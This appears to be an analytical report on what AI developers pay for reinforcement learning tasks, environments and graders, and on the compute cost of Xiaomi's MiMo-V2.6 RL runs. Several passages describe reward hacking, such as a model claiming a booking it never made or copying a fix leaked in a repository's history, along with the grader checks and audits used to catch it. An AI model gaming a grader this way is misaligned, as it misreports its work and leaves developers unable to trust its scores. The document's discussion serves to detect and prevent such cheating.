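Most of the new material developers buy from people is for RL. A delivery usually includes a task, an environment and a grader. Prices range from about $200 for one task to about $300,000 for a detailed copy of a workplace application, so a developer's bill depends heavily on how many of each it buys.

### What developers buy

Early in the AI boom, vendors such as Scale AI hired contractors in poor countries for fairly simple labelling. Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, was one of the first to recruit skilled American professionals, and most of its competitors have since done the same, according to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*.

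The best public evidence on this market comes from Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for Epoch AI in January 2026. Their examples include a copy of Airbnb in which the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and a copy of Excel in which it builds a pivot table that a grader compares with a reference solution. One copy of Excel might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment more often has just one, because it costs little to set up a code repository as it stood before someone fixed a bug.

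*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) counts more than 35 start-ups selling environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. Many hire overseas developers to copy the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies and reuses them for later models. Vendors also build working versions of Slack, Salesforce and Gmail, which a developer can combine into one simulated office.

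Software engineers build the environments, but they rarely know what a good tax return or treatment plan looks like, so vendors hire accountants, doctors and other professionals to devise the tasks, write expected solutions and set the scoring rules. Some vendors also buy the records of failed companies. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (Huang and Wang, 2026), a Chinese investigation of the industry, describes one vendor that looks for bankrupt firms that had about 100 staff at their peak, because their emails, chats and business records show how an office worked.

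### One task from brief to delivery

Huang and Wang give the example of a manager who asks the model to arrange a trip, writing only that he wants to go to Shanghai next week to see someone. The model has to use messages and a calendar to work out whom he means and when they could meet, then plan the trip. The steps below take this task through the checks that buyers and vendors describe.

The vendor first builds a mailbox, a calendar and a booking system for an imaginary company. These have to react to what the model does, so that an email it sends appears in the mailbox and a booking changes the calendar. They also have to return to their starting state before each attempt, and thousands of attempts running at once mustn't affect one another. Some vendors still deliver a fixed recording of one person doing the task, which can't respond when the model tries a different route.

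An expert then writes the rubric. Checking that the model sent an email isn't enough, since the email may have gone to the wrong person or lacked an attachment. Scoring whether the manager would be happy with the itinerary is harder. Some tasks need rubrics with 40 or 50 conditions, or more than 100.

The next check is on difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, so that RL has some success to reinforce. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so the vendor can ask another expert to solve it without seeing the answer. A developer may drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

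Interviewees most stressed the need to check for reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score without doing the job. In the Shanghai task, a grader that read only the model's final message would reward it for claiming a booking it never made. The vendor would have to make the grader inspect the booking system instead, then run the model again and look for other loopholes. One founder said this takes "many many iterations".

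Coding tasks have their own well-known loophole, which is that a repository often contains its later history, including the fix the model is supposed to write. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the RL environments the Chinese company Xiaomi published with its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through this history.

Finally, the buyer decides whether to accept the delivery. Chinese developers typically inspect only 3–5% of the items, according to Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026). It describes an order for 100,000 question-and-answer items at 50 yuan (about $7) each. The order passed through several subcontractors, and the students who did the work received only 1.5–3 yuan an item. Subcontractors on such orders prepared the first 5% carefully and generated the rest with scripts. Buyers have responded by training a model with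 and without each vendor's data, and blacklisting vendors whose data doesn't improve the model.

Developers can also produce coding tasks with almost no human work. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that started from 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. A language model wrote the installation instructions, and a program kept a task only if at least one test failed before the original programmer's fix, every failing test passed after it, and no other test broke. That left 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the starting number. Tasks that pass such a filter can still be unfair. Huang and Wang report that even in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding problems that people had screened, OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it re-examined, and it stopped using the set.

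### Estimating the bill from prices

Interviewees said a task usually costs $200–2,000, though a few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000. SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel's firm, puts the price of a simple website copy at about $20,000, while one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a product like Slack. Contracts often come to six or seven figures a quarter. The sample is small and includes people who sell environments, but a researcher on the buying side gave the same range for tasks.

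Chinese prices from November 2026 are similar. Huang and Wang report 1,000–3,000 yuan (roughly $150–440) for a record of a user's behaviour and about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,500) for a complete record of a piece of work. Vendors base their quotes mainly on what the expert normally earns and how long the work takes, and may add the cost of writing rubrics, building the environment and checking for errors.

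Experts' pay varies widely. At Mercor, a dermatologist can earn $250 an hour, a poet $150 and a marketer writing video captions $45, according to AI Productivity. In late 2025, Mercor cut pay on a labelling project for Meta from $21 an hour to $16. *Feeding the machine* reports that Mercor's competitor Surge AI paid around $30 an hour on its own platform.

These rates allow a rough check on task prices. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. A customer therefore pays about $1.50 for each dollar that an expert earns. If the expert earns $100 an hour, a $200 task covers about 80 minutes of expert time and a $2,000 task covers about 13 hours. A task with a 50-item rubric and a blind solve by a second expert would be hard to produce for $200.

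The table prices a hypothetical order. The number of tasks is close to the 24,667 coding tasks that DeepSeek extracted from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, although DeepSeek didn't have to pay experts to write those. The numbers of website and product copies are guesses.

| Purchase | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tasks at $200–2,000 | $5m | $50m |
| 200 simple website copies at $20,000 | $4m | $4m |
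| 20 complex product copies at $300,000 | $6m | $6m |
| **Total** | **$15m** | **$60m** |
| The same order with exclusive rights | $60m | $300m |

Two founders independently agreed that exclusive deals cost 4–5 times as much as non-exclusive ones, and the last row uses that multiple. The row's figure may be too high, because Kourabi and Patel say that most vendors sell exclusively, so the quoted prices may already include exclusivity. The multiple makes sense for a vendor who could otherwise sell the same environment to four or five developers. It also means that a second developer can sometimes buy similar material for a fraction of what the first one paid.

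Mercor's guide to its own training work describes a project that used far fewer tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Specialists prepared 1,928 tasks to post-train an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the model's first-attempt success rate on a separate 480-task test rose from 16% to 27%. At $200–2,000 each, those tasks would cost $0.4–3.9 million.

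### Estimating spending from vendors' revenues

The most detailed recent figures are for Mercor. The Information, citing the company's financial documents, reports revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025, which implies about $361 million for 2025. Model developers accounted for about 91% of the first-half revenue, and the largest customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mercor's June revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year, and the company expected to reach an annual rate of $2.8 billion by December, as 茄子 also reports. If revenue rises steadily from June to December, it will total $1.2 billion in the second half and about $1.8 billion for the full year.

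Surge's revenue is less certain. Its founder's interview with Forbes put 2024 revenue at about $1.2 billion, and *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives $1.4 billion for 2025, but Kourabi and Patel thought in January 2026 that Surge was earning closer to $1 billion a year. They put Scale AI's 2024 revenue at more than $1.4 billion, whereas *Feeding the machine* gives $870 million. Scale's earlier revenue is a poor guide to 2026 because Meta bought 49% of the company for $14.3 billion in June 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and several other developers then stopped buying from it.

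Mercor's estimated 2026 revenue and Surge's reported 2025 revenue add up to $3.2 billion. The total for 2026 would be higher with Turing, Handshake, Snorkel, what remains of Scale's business and dozens of start-ups included. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites a count that gives four American firms more than 75% of the market. If that is right, all the other vendors together would add less than a third to those four firms' revenue.

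According to Huang (2026), in *本周AI项目推荐*, Handshake, which began as a careers network for students, estimates that several leading AI companies each spend close to $1 billion a year on human data. Spending by three or four such companies would roughly equal the vendors' revenue, but Handshake sells this data and benefits if investors think the market is large.

Like the revenues Zhu and Kang added up, these totals cover far more than one model. Mercor alone serves at least five model developers. Its revenue also comes from preference judgements and written examples, so only part of it comes from RL environments. Mercor is also trying to sell more to ordinary companies. When it raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation in November 2026, its chief executive said it was bringing the same services to businesses that want to adapt open models (Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence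 for the entire economy*).

Revenue is nevertheless a fair measure of what customers pay. Mercor, Surge and Scale all report the full amount before paying contractors, according to TechCrunch's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate*. Adding up vendors' revenues can count the same spending twice when one vendor subcontracts to another.

Vendors' revenue leaves out what developers build themselves. OpenAI is setting up its own human data team to avoid vendors' margins, and xAI has employed its own tutors from the start. Anthropic buys more from outside. Kourabi and Patel believe it works with more than a dozen environment companies and wants many suppliers so that they compete on price. They also believe OpenAI spends more on data overall, though with fewer vendors. Palazzolo, in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, doubts that these start-ups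 can defend their position for long. A fall in their revenue wouldn't prove that models needed less of this work, because developers might have moved it in-house.

### What Chinese developers spend with American vendors

Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. According to EconoTimes, Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers data labelling in general, and Forbes gave no separate amount for RL environments. An even split would be about $83 million per developer, though the biggest companies probably buy much more than the others.

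Z Finance estimates the entire Chinese budget for advanced training data at 1–2 billion yuan, or about $150–300 million. That is consistent with the $500 million figure only if much of the $500 million pays for simpler work or if Z Finance leaves out foreign purchases.

The evidence that vendors sell to Chinese developers is stronger than the evidence of how much they sell. ChinaTalk, a newsletter, linked nine vendors to work for Chinese developers, and data it reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sells to Z.ai and to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and that access to RL environments did much to improve both companies' models. But a data vendor told Huang and Wang that Moonshot rarely buys from outside. Mercor evidently expects more Chinese business. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as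 Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the company plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win customers, including Chinese model developers.

### The argument that compute justifies expensive tasks

Mechanize, a start-up that sells RL environments, argues that developers should pay far more for each task than they used to. Its founders set out the case in August 2025 (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*). They start from the compute that a model uses when it practises on one task:

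500,000 tokens per attempt × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480

They then assume that a developer uses the task in five training runs, some of them experiments, which brings the total to $2,400. They argue that when a developer spends that much on compute, it makes little sense to save money by buying a $100 task that teaches the model little. They predicted that developers would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

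Erdil and colleagues had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and their essay ends with a job advertisement. But the arithmetic is easy to check, and the result depends strongly on the assumptions. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the result.

| Assumption | Compute per task |
|---|---|
| Mechanize's own assumptions | $2,400 |
| 100,000 tokens per attempt instead of 500,000 | $480 |
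| 8 attempts instead of 64 | $300 |
| One training run instead of five | $480 |
| Tokens at cost, if the seller's margin is 85% | $360 |
| Weight updates included, at Olmo 3's ratio | $3,360 |

The 500,000-token figure was a forecast. Erdil and colleagues saw about 100,000 tokens per attempt at the time and projected another year of fivefold growth. They also priced every token as model output, although an agent's transcript includes files and web pages that the model only reads, which developers usually price lower.

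The figure of 64 attempts comes from DeepSeek's R1 model and suits hard tasks. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, 8 attempts have a 15% chance of including a success, while 64 have a 73% chance. Easier tasks need fewer attempts. The figure of five uses is an assumption, which Erdil and colleagues call conservative. OpenAI reuses its website copies, but an individual task loses its value once the model has mastered it.

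xAI charged customers the $15 price for Grok 4. That price is the right one if training displaces paying customers, since the developer then gives up that revenue. For a developer with spare chips, the cost of running the model is more relevant. At the 85% margin reported for Anthropic, $15 of sales would cost $2.25 to supply. The calculation also omits the work of updating the weights. In Olmo 3's run, 8 machines updated the weights for every 20 that generated attempts, which would add 40% to the cost of generation.

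Even if the $2,400 is right, it doesn't settle what a task should cost. That depends on how much better an expensive task is. Suppose a task's training value grows as p^a, where p is its price and a lies between 0 and 1, and each task uses C dollars of compute. The developer gets the most value per dollar at:

p = C × a ÷ (1 − a)

If doubling the price makes a task 41% more useful (a = 0.5), the best price is $2,400, the same as the cost of the compute. If doubling it adds only 7% (a = 0.1), the best price is $267. In both cases the best price rises in proportion to the cost of compute, as Erdil and colleagues argue, but they don't measure a. The prices that Barber and Denain found, $200–2,000, would be best if a were between about 0.08 and 0.45.

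A developer can also avoid wasting compute on bad tasks by testing them before the full run. A few dozen attempts will often expose a task that is impossible or trivial, and people can read the successful attempts for signs of cheating. Testing weakens the case for paying more just to avoid broken tasks, but not the stronger argument that some skills can only be taught with tasks that take an expert many hours to write.

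The prediction that tasks would cost a few thousand dollars each within a year has only partly come true. In January 2026, $2,000 was the top of the usual range, and Chinese buyers were paying up to about $1,500 in November. American prices may have risen since January. Barber and Denain also mention the $2,400 figure, but they take it from Mechanize, so it isn't independent support.

### Purchased data beside compute

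In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. At $1 billion a year, nine months of environments would cost $750 million, or 4% of the $18.8 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first three quarters of 2026. Much of that compute served customers. Roughly $6.5 billion was left for everything else in the first half of the year, and six months of environments would cost about 8% of that. Anthropic may have spent more or less than it discussed.

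The ratio for OpenAI is similar. Barber and Denain cite a projection that it will spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026. If OpenAI is one of the companies that spend close to $1 billion on human data, that is about 5% of its spending on research compute, and twice as much would be only 11%. The largest American developers therefore probably spend 5% to 10% as much on purchased data as on research compute.

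Purchased data can be a larger part of the cost of a single model, because final training runs use only 9.6–22.6% of research compute, by Denain and Wu's estimates. At those shares, all of OpenAI's final runs in a year would account for $1.8–4.3 billion of its $19 billion, and $1 billion of data would equal 23–55% of that amount. This range is an upper limit for $1 billion of data spending, because it assigns every purchase to released models and none to experiments. If purchases are split between experiments and final runs in the same proportion as compute, the figure falls back to 5%.

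The hypothetical order gives a narrower range. For a model whose final runs cost $500 million, $15–60 million of tasks and environments would add 3–12% to the compute bill. Exclusive rights to all of them could raise that to 60%. If the developer used the same purchases equally for a second model, half their cost would be assigned to each model.

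## Counting the compute of a reinforcement learning run

In reinforcement learning (RL), a developer pays for a task once, but the model attempts it many times, and every attempt takes chip time. Few developers publish what this costs, but Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, trained two models in public view in September 2026, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash. A web page showed scores, rollout counts, step times and the running compute bill from the training logs, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026). The web page and Xiaomi's later technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), give enough detail to compare the cost of RL with that of pretraining. For Pro, RL used about 0.4% as many FLOP as pretraining but cost about a fifth as much in dollars, on common assumptions about chip prices.

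### One step of the loop

An RL run is a series of steps. In each step, the model attempts a set of tasks, and then its weights are updated. Xiaomi drew 1,568 tasks per step for each model, of which 68% were coding, 13% visual design and 12% general tool use, with a few on cybersecurity and on following long instructions. The model attempted each task 16 times, producing 25,088 rollouts per step. In a rollout, the model reads files, runs commands, looks at the output and tries again. Rollouts averaged 110,000–150,000 tokens.

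Graders then score the rollouts. For a coding task, the basic score is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. Subtracting the group's average from each score, as in Olmo 3's run, gives the group-relative advantage.

Suppose a model makes four attempts to fix a bug, and two of them pass the tests.

| Rollout | Score | Advantage | Advantage after a quality check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: passes with a small, precise change | 1 | +0.50 | +0.67 |
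| B: passes, but with needless changes elsewhere | 1 | +0.50 | +0.33 |
| C: fails | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| D: fails | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The last column follows a method Xiaomi used for most of its coding tasks. A second model, working as an agent, inspects all the attempts together and ranks the ones that passed. Here it gives B half the weight of A, and the training code rescales the two so that they still add up to 1. If the grader finds that B copied a published fix, it sets B's score to 0. The group average then drops to 0.25, A's advantage becomes +0.75, and the other three attempts get −0.25.

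Finally, the training code updates the weights to make the tokens that the model wrote in A and B more probable and those in C and D less probable, in proportion to the advantages. The model also has to process the files and test results it read, because what it wrote depended on them. Those tokens add to the compute even though the model isn't trained to predict them.

The original version of this algorithm, GRPO, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the coding company Cursor left out this step when training its Composer 2 model because it magnifies trivial differences. If three attempts score 1 and the fourth scores 0.98 for a slightly clumsy style, dividing gives the fourth an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had scored 0.

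The next step starts with the updated model. The number of attempts per task varies between developers, from a few to hundreds, according to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025).

### The formulas

With N active weights (those that each token passes through) and D tokens, the rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token gives:

pretraining FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

In RL, the model first produces the rollouts, which involves only prediction (2 of the 6 FLOP), and then trains on them:

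RL FLOP ≈ 2 × N × G + 6 × N × T + grading + attention

G is the number of tokens in all the rollouts, including what the model read, and T is the number in the rollouts that the developer trains on. G is larger if the developer throws some rollouts away. If it keeps them all, G equals T and the first two terms add up to 8 × N × T. Dividing by the pretraining formula makes N cancel:

RL ÷ pretraining ≈ (8 × T) ÷ (6 × D)

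A rough FLOP ratio for any model therefore needs only two token counts, which developers disclose more often than they disclose costs.

The attention term covers the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones in the same session. It is small for short texts and grows with their length. In Pro, 60 of the 70 layers look back only 128 tokens, so almost all of the cost comes from the 10 layers that look back over everything. Each of those has 128 attention heads, and every head does 2 × (192 + 128) FLOP per earlier token:

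attention FLOP per token ≈ 10 × 128 × 2 × (192 + 128) × earlier tokens ≈ 819,000 × earlier tokens

Attention takes as much arithmetic as the active weights when a token has about 103,000 tokens before it. Tokens in a 128,000-token rollout have 64,000 before them on average, so attention adds about 62% to the FLOP from the active weights.

### MiMo-V2.6-Pro in FLOP

Pro has 1.02 trillion weights, of which 42 billion are active, and Xiaomi pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens:

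6 × 42 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP

RL used 2.7–3.7 billion tokens a step. Xiaomi's timeline of the run covers 30 steps, and 新智元's *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology press, also reports 30 steps for each model and about 750,000 rollouts. That matches 30 × 25,088. At 3.2 billion tokens a step, the run trained on 96 billion tokens:

8 × 42 billion × 96 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP

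This is 0.43% of the pretraining figure, not counting attention and grading. The next table changes the assumptions one at a time. The first two changes use Xiaomi's figures, and the middle three are guesses because they can't be worked out from Xiaomi's published totals.

| Assumption | RL as a share of pretraining FLOP |
|---|---|
| 3.2 billion tokens a step, no rollouts thrown away | 0.43% |
| 2.7 or 3.7 billion tokens a step | 0.36% or 0.49% |
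| Attention counted in both stages | 0.60% |
| Half of all groups thrown away | 0.53% |
| Every rollout interrupted halfway and read again from the start | 0.48% |
| Grading uses as many FLOP per dollar as rollouts do | 0.46% |
| The last four together | 1.0% |

The attention row assumes that each rollout is one unbroken session and that pretraining used passages of 32,000 tokens throughout. But Xiaomi lengthened the passages to 256,000 tokens partway through, which would lower the ratio. Rollouts of very uneven length would raise it, because attention compute grows with the square of the length.

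The token count is also slightly uncertain. According to 爱范儿's *罗福莉也学雷军玩直播！小米新模型训练首次公开，一小时狂烧20万* (2026), the live page showed on 17 September that Pro had finished 12 steps and used 25.1 billion tokens, or 2.1 billion a step, which is below the range in Xiaomi's report. If the other 18 steps were within the range, the total was 74–92 billion tokens and the ratio was 0.33–0.41%. None of these changes brings RL much above 1% of pretraining.

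### The same run in dollars

Xiaomi puts the cost of Pro's RL at $2.6 million (新智元 gives $2.62 million) and Flash's at about $0.9 million. Rollouts made up 43.8% of Pro's RL cost, training 43.5% and grading 12.7%.

Xiaomi's report has no matching figure for pretraining, so that has to come from the FLOP. Assume a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, 35% utilisation and a price of $2 per chip-hour:

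7.6 × 10^24 ÷ (10^15 × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 6.0 million chip-hours ≈ $12 million

RL then cost 22% as much as pretraining, and would be 18% of the total if these were the model's only costs. Flash has 15 billion active weights and was pretrained on 48 trillion tokens. Under the same assumptions, its pretraining cost $6.9 million, and RL cost 12% of that amount.

The weak point is the pretraining estimate's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. That is reasonable for GPUs under a long contract, but Xiaomi seems to have priced its RL much higher. 爱范儿 reports that the two runs together cost about $30,900 an hour, and 新智元 mentions some 4,000 GPUs. That works out to about $7.70 per GPU-hour if the runs shared those GPUs, or about $3.90 if each run had 4,000 of its own. Even the lower figure is nearly twice the assumed price.

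The runs' duration supports the same conclusion. 新智元 says both runs finished in under six days, and 4,000 chips can supply at most 576,000 chip-hours in that time. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $1.15 million, less than half of Pro's bill alone.

| Assumptions for pretraining | Pretraining cost | RL relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| $2 per chip-hour, 35% utilisation | $12.0m | 22% |
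| $2, 41% utilisation (as in Olmo 3) | $10.2m | 26% |
| $2, 25% utilisation | $16.8m | 16% |
| $3.90, 35% utilisation | $23.4m | 11% |
| $7.70, 35% utilisation | $46.2m | 6% |

The last two rows apply the same price to both stages, so they are ratios of chip-hours. For the share of chip time that went into RL, 6–11% is a better estimate than a fifth. If Xiaomi used newer chips with twice the assumed peak speed, pretraining would have needed half as many chip-hours and these two figures would double. The 22% is right if Xiaomi pretrained on cheap reserved capacity and ran RL on expensive chips, or used a higher internal price for its public page.

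The bill works out to about $3.50 for each of Pro's rollouts, including its share of training and grading, and about $56 for a group of 16. Mechanize, in arguing for expensive tasks, assumed that a single training run would cost $480 per task. That figure is higher mostly because Mechanize assumed 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each. Its assumed price of $15 per million tokens was closer to the roughly $12 that Xiaomi spent on producing rollouts.

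At $56 of compute per group, a $200 task would have to be used in three or four such runs before the compute spent on it exceeded its price. Buying a new $200 task for each of the run's 47,040 groups would have cost $9.4 million, well over three times as much as the compute. Xiaomi avoided much of this expense by having agents turn public code, bug reports and its own employees' requests into tasks, though it also licensed some from vendors.

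The $2.6 million covers only the main RL run, so it is a minimum for Pro's post-training. It excludes the short round of supervised fine-tuning before the run and the distillation after it, in which specialist teacher models scored Pro's own attempts token by token. It also excludes experiments and the cost of the teachers, some of which had themselves been trained with RL. In one experiment, Xiaomi trained Pro for 20 steps without freezing the router, the part of the network that assigns tokens to experts, and the load on the experts became badly unbalanced. If those steps were as large as the ones in the final run, that test alone cost about $1.7 million.

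RL would need 22.5 trillion tokens, or about 7,000 steps of this size, to match Pro's pretraining in FLOP. To match it in dollars, at $2 for pretraining, it would need only about 140 steps. Xiaomi stopped after 30 steps. Larger runs are already technically possible. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (December 2026) describes RL for the company's M4 model, which has 3 trillion weights, on a cluster of 10,000 accelerators.

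### Why the dollars exceed the FLOP

RL's share is about 50 times larger in dollars than in FLOP. Differences in chip prices account for a factor of two to four, and lower utilisation accounts for the remaining factor of 13 to 26. If Xiaomi paid $7.70 per chip-hour, the run took about 340,000 chip-hours and did 2.6% of the useful arithmetic the chips could have done. At $3.90, the figure is 1.3%. Counting attention raises these figures to 4.3% and 2.1%.

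Denain and Wu gave two ranges for RL utilisation, 5–20% and 1–10%. Xiaomi's run supports the lower range. An analyst who assumed 10% utilisation for this run would underestimate its cost by a factor of about four at the higher chip price and about eight at the lower price.

#### Writing one token at a time

In training, the chips process all the tokens of a rollout at once, because the text already exists. When the model generates text, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chips must run the model again for every token. Each run requires fetching the weights from memory, and the chips spend most of the time waiting for data instead of calculating.

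Xiaomi's bill shows the effect without any assumption about prices. Rollouts and training cost almost the same, but training did three times as much arithmetic, so a FLOP spent on rollouts cost about three times as much. (If Xiaomi threw away half the rollouts, the true ratio is about 1.5.)

The standard remedy is to run many rollouts in parallel, so that the chips fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. This works less well for a mixture-of-experts model. Pro sends each token to 8 of 384 experts, so each expert handles one token in 48 on average, and the developer needs a much larger batch to use each fetched weight for as many tokens.

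Long sessions make large batches difficult. The chips store intermediate results for every earlier token in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache holds 25,600 numbers per token across Pro's 10 long-range layers. At two bytes each, a session of 128,000 tokens fills 6.5 gigabytes and one of a million tokens fills 51 gigabytes, so a single chip can hold only a few million-token sessions.

The chips also have to read this cache for every new token, and rollouts can't share it the way they share the weights. If a chip reads 3 terabytes a second, reading the cache takes 1.1 milliseconds halfway through an average rollout. The chip could do about 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP in that time, but generating the token takes only 0.14 × 10^12 FLOP, including attention. Utilisation therefore could not exceed about 12%, even if fetching the weights took no time.

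Xiaomi raised this limit with speculative decoding. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so each read of the cache covers several tokens. Xiaomi tuned the draft model on early rollouts from the run and used lower precision for it, which together increased output per machine by about 10%.

#### Waiting for slow rollouts

Some agent tasks take five minutes and others take hours. In the simplest form of RL, every chip waits for the last rollout to finish before the update begins. If rollouts average half an hour and the slowest takes five hours, the rollout slots on the chips are in use only a tenth of the time.

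The problem is severe when a run mixes different kinds of tasks. Xiaomi compared 25 sources of tasks and found that average rollout times differed by up to a factor of 66. Both Xiaomi and Cursor therefore generate rollouts and train at the same time. When Xiaomi has enough finished rollouts for a batch, it interrupts the rest, updates the weights and resumes the interrupted rollouts with the new weights. Their KV cache was computed with the old weights, so the chips must process the whole session again before the model can write another token. Cursor's system also switches to new weights in the middle of a rollout.

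A rollout that began under much older weights is a poor guide to how the current model behaves, so the lag has to be limited. Xiaomi set the limit at four. It also found that collecting the first batch after a start took about 1.8 times as long as in steady operation, because all the slow tasks had to begin from scratch. It filled some of the gap by reusing rollouts it had already collected.

Even a rollout that runs smoothly leaves the chips idle while the model waits for a test suite or a web page. Xiaomi moves the cache of a waiting session to ordinary memory so that another session can use the chip. Patel and AJ point out that most environments run on separate servers without GPUs, another expense that a FLOP count doesn't include. Cursor needed so many virtual machines for its environments that it spread them over four regions, and each of its clusters can run hundreds of thousands of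 them.

#### Throwing away groups

Xiaomi drops any group whose 16 attempts all get the same score, but only after paying to generate it.

How often all 16 attempts get the same result depends on the task's difficulty. It almost never happens when the model succeeds half the time. At a 5% success rate, all 16 fail 44% of the time, and at 2% they fail 72% of the time. Environment buyers often accept tasks with a pass rate of 2–3%, so more than half of the rollouts on the hardest tasks they buy can be wasted.

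For tasks that the model nearly always passes, Xiaomi reduced the waste by scoring the quality of each solution as well as the test result, so sixteen correct answers can still receive different scores.

#### Training on long, uneven sessions

Training was cheaper per FLOP than generation, but far less efficient than pretraining. It cost $7.70 per chip-hour and reached about 5% utilisation, or 7% with attention included. In pretraining, a developer cuts the text into pieces of equal length and gives every chip the same amount of work. Rollouts vary in length, up to a million tokens, so a chip with short ones finishes early and sits idle until the others are done.

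Cursor sorts its rollouts before each update so that every group of chips gets a similar load, accounting for the extra attention compute that long rollouts need. Xiaomi balances its batches too, but in one fairly even batch, the chips holding certain experts still received more than 30 times the average number of tokens and ran out of memory.

#### Failures

That overload was one of several faults that interrupted Xiaomi's runs. Chips had memory errors. The Pro run lost its network connection to the grader after step 14, and Xiaomi had to restart the run. Another time, the software that assigns rollouts to chips underestimated how much memory the remaining rollouts would need, because its estimate was based mostly on short ones, which finish first. After a restart, the chips must again wait for the first slow rollouts.

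Pretraining runs fail too, but an RL run has more parts that can break, including graders, environments and the servers that generate text. Cursor ran these as services separate from training, so training continued through several partial or complete outages of those services. It also saved snapshots of unfinished rollouts to avoid repeating hours of work on a coding task.

### What the money bought

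During the run, Pro's score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE, a test of long software projects that wasn't among the training tasks. Flash's score rose from 48.7 to 65.7 at a third of the cost. Each point gained cost about $185,000 for Pro and $50,000 for Flash. Small differences in score are not reliable evidence of improvement, because both scores are averages over only three attempts and fluctuated between checkpoints.

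The test scores are better evidence of progress than the scores on the training tasks. Xiaomi reports that fewer than 2% of rollouts involved confirmed cheating, but CMLKevin and Sun's audit found leaked information in two-thirds of the environments the company published.

Most of Pro's improvement over its predecessor came before RL. The predecessor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 19.0 on the same test, and 新智元 reports that both models use the same pretrained base. Pro had therefore gained 39 points before the RL run began, most likely from new mid-training and fine-tuning on records of agents at work. Xiaomi doesn't give the cost of that stage, which may well have been higher than that of the RL run. The final distillation broadened the model's abilities but barely changed its DeepSWE score, which ended at 71.9.

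## Judging reports that reinforcement learning now rivals pretraining

Since July 2025, xAI and Cursor have each indicated that they spent at least as much compute on later training as on pretraining. Such comparisons can depend heavily on the unit. For MiMo-V2.6-Pro, RL came to about 0.4% of pretraining in FLOP and as much as 22% in dollars. The ratios outsiders can check are all far below parity, and the claims of parity rest on a chart, a caption and a few remarks. Those claims could still be true if compute is measured in chip-hours.

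### A test for any reported ratio

Five questions settle what a reported ratio means:

- Who says it? A developer that publishes chip-hours or token counts gives outsiders something to check. A slide at a product launch doesn't.
- What is in the numerator? It may be the final RL run, all of post-training, or everything after the base model, including mid-training. It may or may not include specialist models that the developer later merged.
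- What is in the denominator? RL that equals pretraining is 100% of pretraining but only 50% of the total. The denominator may also be a whole company's compute, as in SemiAnalysis's 55% estimate.
- What is the unit? If RL runs at 5% utilisation and pretraining at 35%, equal chip-hours mean that RL did only a seventh as much arithmetic.
- Whose pretraining is it? A company that starts from another developer's open model may compare its own spending with the other developer's, or leave the other developer's out.

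### From InstructGPT to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT passes the test easily. It measures compute in petaFLOP/s-days, or days of arithmetic at 10^15 FLOP per second. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 and its RL took 60, together 1.8% of pretraining. OpenAI paid for the pretraining as well as the later training. The 1.8% excludes compute for the smaller reward model and pay for the people who wrote and ranked answers.

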